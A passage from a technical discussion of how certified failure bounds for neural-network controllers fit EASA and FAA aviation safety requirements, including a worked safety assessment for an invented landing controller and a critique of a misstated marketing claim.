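| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion for the aircraft's computer has not harmed the network's properties | Evidence that differences stay within tolerance, probably with formal methods |

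EASA accepts a number as evidence most plainly in MOC SA-01-7. Where an applicant needs a quantitative safety assessment, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. MOC SA-01-8 lets the applicant derive this estimate from the estimated error rate in service, with a margin based on the generalisation bound. EASA warns that such rates are averages. A network with an error rate of 0.5 per cent may be wrong nearly every time at one taxiway junction, so the applicant also has to look for conditions where errors cluster and find a remedy for them.

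EASA suggests nine steps for getting from a network's performance metrics to failure probabilities and safety requirements. Engineers describe the inputs and outputs, list the ways the network can fail, choose metrics and translate them into probabilities. They then add the margin for generalisation, recalculate, work out how later processing changes the result, study the regions with many errors, and write the safety requirements.

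The seventh step covers later processing, such as the voting rule in Pai's sign detector. This rule helps far less when errors occur together. For duplicated functions, EASA tells applicants to check that items meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors.

EASA also handles some uncertainty with numbers and some with process requirements. Under MOC SA-01-5, applicants assess the effects of aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise, and account for them in any quantitative assessment. They address epistemic uncertainty, such as gaps in the training data, through learning assurance, a set of requirements on how they collect data, train and test. In the terms of the earlier section on model doubt, a certificate's y belongs in the calculation, while EASA expects good practice to keep x small and doesn't ask anyone to state its value. An assessor can still state x, and a safety case that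 omitted it would be weaker, because x may well be the largest term.

### Where a certificate would fit

None of these objectives was written for a closed-loop certificate. LM-13 is the closest in subject, since EASA calls formal methods "promising" for showing robustness. But EASA adds that they appear limited to local evaluations, such as proving that small changes to one image cannot alter the network's output. It suggests using them to search for inputs that make the network err, so that developers can add those inputs to the training data.

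A closed-loop certificate covers a whole region of states, which a local evaluation does not, but it replaces the camera with a model, so it could not stand in for the test results that LM-09 and IMP-08 require. It fits best in SA-01, between the network's error rate and the system's failure probability. Păsăreanu and colleagues have already done part of this by putting measured error frequencies into a model of the taxiing aircraft. An applicant could go further by replacing each measured frequency with its upper limit, proving a bound for the closed loop, and using the result in the safety assessment. The certificate would then replace the assumption that successive errors are independent with an explicit model of how each error moves the aircraft, though the model would still need an assumption about how errors in successive images are related.

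Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and then simplify its arithmetic for the aircraft, so the flying version can give slightly different answers. If the engineers prove, for IMP-06, that this conversion never changes the steering command by more than 0.1 degrees, the analyst can treat that 0.1 degrees as one more bounded disturbance and check the certificate again. Without such a proof, the certificate covers only the network as it was before conversion. A network that goes on learning in service would also keep changing after it was certified, and EASA does not accept such networks at this stage.

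DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal proofs in place of some tests if the method is sound. The program that checks the certificate also needs qualification, a form of approval for development tools, if a mistake in it could let an error through. The software that trains the certificate does not have to be reliable if a small, qualified checker verifies the result, because finding a certificate and checking it are separate tasks. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, where a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

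After approval, the applicant must still meet objectives SA-02 and SA-03 by recording data in service and setting thresholds that show whether the design assumptions still hold. The taxi example assumes that one run in a thousand starts outside the initial set, so the operator should see about ten such starts in 10,000 runs. If the alarm were set at 25, the chance of a false alarm would be below one in 10,000. But if the true rate doubled, the alarm would sound only about 16 per cent of the time, so the operator would need a longer period or a lower threshold to catch the change reliably.

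### The highest levels remain closed

Under MOC SA-01-1, EASA will initially not accept applications whose machine-learning parts contain items at level A or B, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives still lack a means of compliance. It will review this limit as experience accumulates. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without labelled answers, it accepts items only up to level D.

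This changes how published certificates compare with targets. Level C corresponds to major conditions, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so a network acting without other protection could not be approved for the catastrophic class even with a certificate of 10⁻¹². The best certificates for small test problems already reach 10⁻⁶ per run, which is within the major limit for a function used once per flight. For a first application, the lack of an aircraft model therefore matters more than the three powers of ten between these certificates and the catastrophic limit.

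Applicants mostly need quantitative assessments for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, so a certificate's formal role is clearest where EASA does not yet accept a network at the corresponding level.

Runtime assurance might get around the limit by allowing a level C network in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, but EASA's wording leaves this unclear. EASA says applicants should not reduce assurance levels "for items within AI/ML constituents", where a constituent is the part of the system that contains the network. If this rules out only splitting the level among the parts of one constituent, a network behind a level A monitor could qualify at level C. If it also rules out credit for the monitor, the network would need level A, and EASA would refuse it. An applicant should settle this with EASA before designing an aircraft around this approach.

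### From concept paper to regulation

EASA has since moved towards formal rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act and says it aims to maintain the current level of safety. The draft covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Under EASA's classification, a taxiing controller that a pilot monitors and can always override would be a cooperating system (Level 2), while one that steers with little or no supervision would be advanced automation (Level 3).

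The framework behind the proposal requires evidence that a system performs its function reliably within its declared conditions, including robustness tests, monitoring in service and a clear link to the safety assessment. The Concept Paper covers the same subjects, so an applicant who prepares for SA-01, LM-04 and LM-09 will have much of what the rules are likely to require. The proposed specifications are general, though, and do not by themselves amend the rules for large aircraft or change the 10⁻⁹ target.

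EASA plans to make that connection in a second proposal. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue it in 2026, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will link the generic framework to existing aviation regulations. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or issued the second proposal.

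In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends Issue 2 to Level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. Including reinforcement learning is important for certificates because researchers usually train neural controllers this way.

The draft also seems to loosen the rules on assurance levels. An unsigned blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a "net safety benefit" provision that could lower the required level by one for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer, except for the most catastrophic conditions. According to the blog, developers could also gather experience in "shadow operations", with the system running but not in control. Those hours would be a good test of how well a network reads images but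 poor evidence of how it performs in a closed loop, because someone else is steering and the network's mistakes don't affect the aircraft's path.

### The joint industry standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detail, as they do with DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been working on a standard for machine learning since 2019. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming to publish it in December 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that the target was June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

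The draft released for comment in August 2025 was titled "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". The current title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning. Both titles suggest a successor to DO-178C that sets objectives for how developers work, more than a source of acceptable failure rates. The standard is therefore unlikely to specify how small a certified bound has to be.

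EUROCAE plans separate reports with supporting information, use cases and a gap analysis for reinforcement learning, all with a target date of June 2027. Until then, the standard may not fully cover neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning, even after it is published.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It contains guiding principles and a plan of work, but no equivalent of EASA's numbered objectives. The FAA intends to work within the existing aviation safety system, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A certificate suits learned AI because the network in service is the same one the analyst checked.

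Since then the FAA has acted mostly through research and cooperation. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, it sat with Boeing, Thales and others on the group that helped develop EASA's first proposal. In June 2026 the US transport department's repository added *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that evaluated verification methods. The report finds great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The same month, the FAA and EASA said that regular leadership reviews would track their work on certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, 2026).

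An American applicant would therefore have to negotiate the evidence with the FAA project by project. The 25.1309 rule and its circular still apply, and the applicant would propose how a certified bound supports the safety assessment. EASA's objectives are a reasonable template for that proposal, though the FAA need not accept them.

### Should a learned component have a failure probability?

Engineers disagree about whether a certified failure probability belongs in the fault tree. In a footnote to the means of compliance that call for probabilities, EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It cites a 2021 white paper by the certification workgroup of DEEL, a research project on dependable AI.

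One argument against accepting a failure probability for a neural network is that its error rate depends on the images it is given, so a figure measured at ten airports may be wrong at the eleventh. A bearing's maker, by contrast, can measure its wear rate on a test rig. The network's error rate is also an average, so it can be low even if the network always fails in one place. And someone who sees 10⁻⁷ in a fault tree may not ask how the engineers chose their test images, which a process standard would require them to explain.

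Supporters reply that a fault tree with no entry for the network's errors treats their probability as zero, which is indefensible when the developers have measured an error rate of one image in ten. This is Pai's reason for adding the entry. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally that debates about whether a process works are themselves about probability. Other components' failure rates also depend on their surroundings. Bearings, for example, fail sooner in heat and dust, so engineers quote a rate for stated conditions.

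The supporters have the better argument for any network whose errors are frequent enough to count. The objection about surroundings still matters, especially for stricter targets, because engineers can list the conditions that affect a bearing much more easily than those that affect a camera. By the zero-failure rule, a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours in a year without a failure could support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so service experience can expose a wrong figure at that level fairly quickly. It cannot do so for a rate of 10⁻⁹, which would rest almost entirely on the model of the surroundings, the part that the critics distrust.

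## A complete assessment of one certificate

This example applies every step from the earlier sections to an invented neural controller. The controller lands a large airliner, taking control 100 feet above the runway and steering until the aircraft has slowed to 60 knots. Under the certificate, a landing fails if any landing gear strays more than 15 metres from the centreline of the runway, which is 45 metres wide. If that happens, a monitor switches control to a conventional backup, which climbs away if the aircraft is still airborne and otherwise steers and brakes. An aircraft must cross the 15-metre limit before it can leave the runway, so the certified bound also covers runway excursions.

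The aviation authorities jointly treat leaving the runway above 60 knots as catastrophic, so the limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Every input below is an assumption, and the last column gives the kind of evidence that could support it.

| Input | Assumed value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit on failure, from any start in the certified set | 10⁻⁶ per landing | A checked proof about the model |
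| Use | One landing per two-hour flight | Airline schedules |
| Starts outside the certified set | 10⁻⁵ of landings | 300,000 recorded approaches with none outside, for 95 per cent confidence |
| Model doubt | 10⁻³ | Judgement, helped by the record of earlier models |
| Failure-free landings | 10,000 | About eight months of flying by ten aircraft |
| Monitor or backup fails when needed | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 provoked handovers without a failure, for 95 per cent confidence |
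| Common causes of failure | None at first | Analysis of shared sensors, power supplies and models |

### The running total

| After adding | Calculation | Limit per landing | Limit per flight hour | Strictest class met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate alone | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Major |
| Uncovered starts | 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Major |
| Model doubt | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Minor |
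| 10,000 failure-free landings | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ + 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Major |
| Monitor and backup | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Hazardous |

The hourly column gives the per-landing figures divided by the mean flight time of two hours, which is the EASA method described in "Converting a bound per episode into a rate per flight hour". The FAA would divide by one hour because the hazard is confined to a single phase of flight, so its hourly figures would equal the per-landing figures. The classes would not change, but the two results of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would count as major only with the FAA's factor-of-two tolerance.

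The final total meets the limit for the hazardous category, but the hazard is catastrophic. The total is 5.5 times the catastrophic limit by EASA's method and 11 times by the FAA's, and both exceed the tolerance of a factor of three.

Adding the uncovered starts, as in "Reading what a certificate guarantees", makes the total 11 times larger. The assumed probability of an uncovered start, 10⁻⁵, is demanding because a start includes the weather as well as the aircraft's position. The FAA accepts a probability of 10⁻² per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing, or 3 × 10⁻³ based on research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. If the certified set stopped at 20 knots and crews could use the controller in stronger winds, the probability of an uncovered start would be in the thousandths. The example therefore assumes that the flight manual forbids landing with the controller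 in crosswinds above 20 knots, and that the certificate covers crosswinds up to 30 knots to allow for outdated wind reports.

The next two rows use the formulas in "Adding doubt about the model". Salako and Muhammad's general solution for failure-free testing gives the same total for the 10,000 clean landings.

A landing that the backup rescued has to count as a failure in this record, even if nobody on board noticed. Otherwise the record describes the system with its backup, and multiplying by the backup's failure probability would count the backup's benefit twice. The recorded landings also have to resemble those in service.

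*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for structured safety arguments, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, so it is useful to ask how likely this record would be if the controller were bad. A controller that fails once in 1,000 landings would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000 landings without a failure, so the record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. It is only weak evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

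The last row multiplies by the backup's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, taken from "Using a monitor and a backup to relax the controller's budget". About nine-tenths of the demands in the calculation come from uncovered starts, where the aircraft is already out of position or in unusual weather. If the backup failed on one in ten of those demands, the total would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and the system would meet only the major limit.

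### A target that already exists for automatic landings

Conventional automatic landing systems have their own targets, stated per landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits the probability that the outboard landing gear touches down more than 21 metres from the centreline of a 45-metre runway. The limit is 10⁻⁶ when all the variables follow their usual distributions. It is 10⁻⁵ when one variable is held at its most adverse value and the others vary as usual, with a separate adjustment for wind.

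These limits cover the scatter of touchdowns caused by wind, guidance signals and equipment tolerances. A closed-loop certificate covers much the same thing, a working controller under random disturbances. An applicant might therefore argue that the controller's errors belong under the 10⁻⁶ limit and that the 10⁻⁹ limit is for faults. However, EASA's Concept Paper counts a network's errors as failure modes in the safety assessment, which suggests that the stricter limit would still apply. Under the 10⁻⁶ limit, the certificate alone would narrowly pass. With uncovered starts, the bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would be 11 times too high, and with the monitor and backup it would pass easily.

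The same rule lists touchdown hazards that the invented certificate leaves out:

- landing less than 60 metres past the start of the runway
- landing more than 823 metres past it
- exceeding the structural load limit
- banking so far that a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground first

Each needs its own bound. An aircraft can stay within 15 metres of the centreline and still run off the far end.

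### Varying one input at a time

The next table shows how the total changes when each input is made ten times worse, then ten times better, with the others held at their assumed values. The starting total is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

| Input | Worse value | New total | Better value | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor or backup fails | 1 in 100 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
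| Starts outside the certified set | 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Certified limit per landing | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Model doubt | 10⁻² | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Failure-free landings | 1,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Common-cause share | 1% instead of none | 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ | – | – |

A common-cause share of only 1 per cent raises the total more than any of the tenfold errors, and even that share may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to estimate what fraction of failures shared a cause. They recommend shares of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. At 15 per cent, the total here would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, which meets only the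 major limit. Their figures are for groups of similar equipment, such as valves or gas detectors, and a neural controller should have less in common with a conventional backup, but an assessor should not accept 1 per cent just because it sounds small.

Reducing the certified failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ per landing would be a remarkable research result, but it would lower the total by only 9 per cent.

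Catching uncovered starts would lower the total far more. Suppose the aircraft checks its position, speed and wind before the neural controller takes over, and goes around if they are outside the certified set. If the check catches 99 per cent of uncovered starts, the total falls to 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the catastrophic limit. The check would add about 10⁻⁵ go-arounds per flight, a small increase on the FAA's accepted figure of 7 × 10⁻⁴. But a common-cause share of 1 per cent would bring the total back up to 6.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the designers would have to address both uncovered starts and common-cause failures.

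The table's values for model doubt and the number of landings make up for each other, which is the only reason either looks unimportant. With no landings, the total would be 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. A hundred landings, which EASA describes as typical for validating a landing simulation, would bring it down to 7.3 × 10⁻⁹. The other 9,900 landings mainly protect against a poor guess at the doubt. If the doubt should have been 0.1, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ after 100 landings but only 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ after 10,000.

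That protection is valuable because nobody can measure the doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses the same problem in safety arguments for the most capable AI models. It applies the methods of *Assurance 2.0*, which may allow useful comparisons even if they cannot give an absolute probability that the main claim is true. The landing controller's total rises by about a third when the doubt rises a hundredfold, and this low sensitivity is more useful than a carefully argued value for the doubt.

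The FAA similarly asks applicants who cannot validate an important assumption to either build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion is insensitive to the uncertainty. By EASA's division, the conclusion that this system meets the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ holds under every change in the table. It fails if uncovered starts and backup failures are both ten times worse, which raises the total to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

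### The claim as an assessor should write it

The FAA expects a safety analysis to state the system's boundaries, each failure condition with its class and probability, the data sources, the assumptions, the precautions against common-cause failures and any required crew action. For landing systems, EASA also lists conditions that the demonstration must cover, including flap settings, weight, centre of gravity, wind and guidance signals. A claim for the invented controller, without the extra check on starts, could read as follows.

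| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Result | The average probability per flight hour of the hazard below is at most 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the neural controller, monitor and backup together. This is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per landing, divided by a mean flight of two hours. The FAA's one-hour rule gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. |
| Hazard | A landing gear leaves the runway above 60 knots because the controller steers wrongly. We class this as catastrophic. The figure excludes short, long and hard landings, and excursions caused by hardware faults. |
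| Operating conditions | Runways at least 45 metres wide and no higher than 2,500 feet. Reported crosswind of 20 knots or less. All approved flap settings, weights and centres of gravity. All engines running. The network is the version named in the certificate, as installed on the aircraft. |
| What the certificate proves | In the stated model, a landing that starts in the certified set fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶. |
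| Assumptions | At most one landing in 100,000 starts outside the certified set. The probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters is 10⁻³, which is our judgement. The monitor or backup fails in at most 1 in 1,000 demands, including those from uncovered starts. No common cause defeats both the controller and its protection. We take no credit for action by the crew. |
| Evidence | An independent check of the certificate. 300,000 recorded approaches, none outside the certified set. 10,000 landings in service conditions without a handover. 3,000 provoked handovers without a failure. The limits on uncovered starts and backup failures each have 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. |
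| Sensitivity | If common causes account for 1 per cent of the controller's failures, the result is 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. |
| Conclusion | The result is within the hazardous limit but 5.5 times the catastrophic limit. It does not show that the system complies. |

The wording separates the proved figure from the assumed ones, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it and recalculate. For example, someone who thinks the backup fails once in 100 demands can multiply the result by ten.

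### The same result, misstated

A company that wanted to sell the controller might write this instead:

> Our neural landing controller is formally proven to be 99.99999945 per cent safe. Its failure rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ meets the aviation standard of one in a billion, and 10,000 flawless landings confirm it.

Both sentences use numbers from the assessment, and nearly every phrase is wrong.

| Phrase | Error |
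|---|---|
| "Our neural landing controller" | The figure belongs to the controller, monitor and backup together. The controller alone has a limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times higher. |
| "formally proven" | The proof covers only the 10⁻⁶ per landing, in the model and from the certified set. The other inputs are estimates and judgements. |
| "99.99999945 per cent safe" | The percentage has no unit of time and names no hazard. It ignores short, long and hard landings, and the two decimal places that follow all the nines suggest a precision that the inputs do not have. |
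| "failure rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹" | This is an upper limit that depends on the assumptions, not a measured or predicted rate. The phrase also leaves out "per flight hour". |
| "meets the aviation standard" | The limit is 5.5 times too high for a catastrophic condition, or 11 times by the FAA's method. Even a figure below 10⁻⁹ would not be enough without a fail-safe design. |
| "10,000 flawless landings confirm it" | By themselves, these landings support a limit of only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour at 95 per cent confidence, some 27,000 times higher than the figure they supposedly confirm. |
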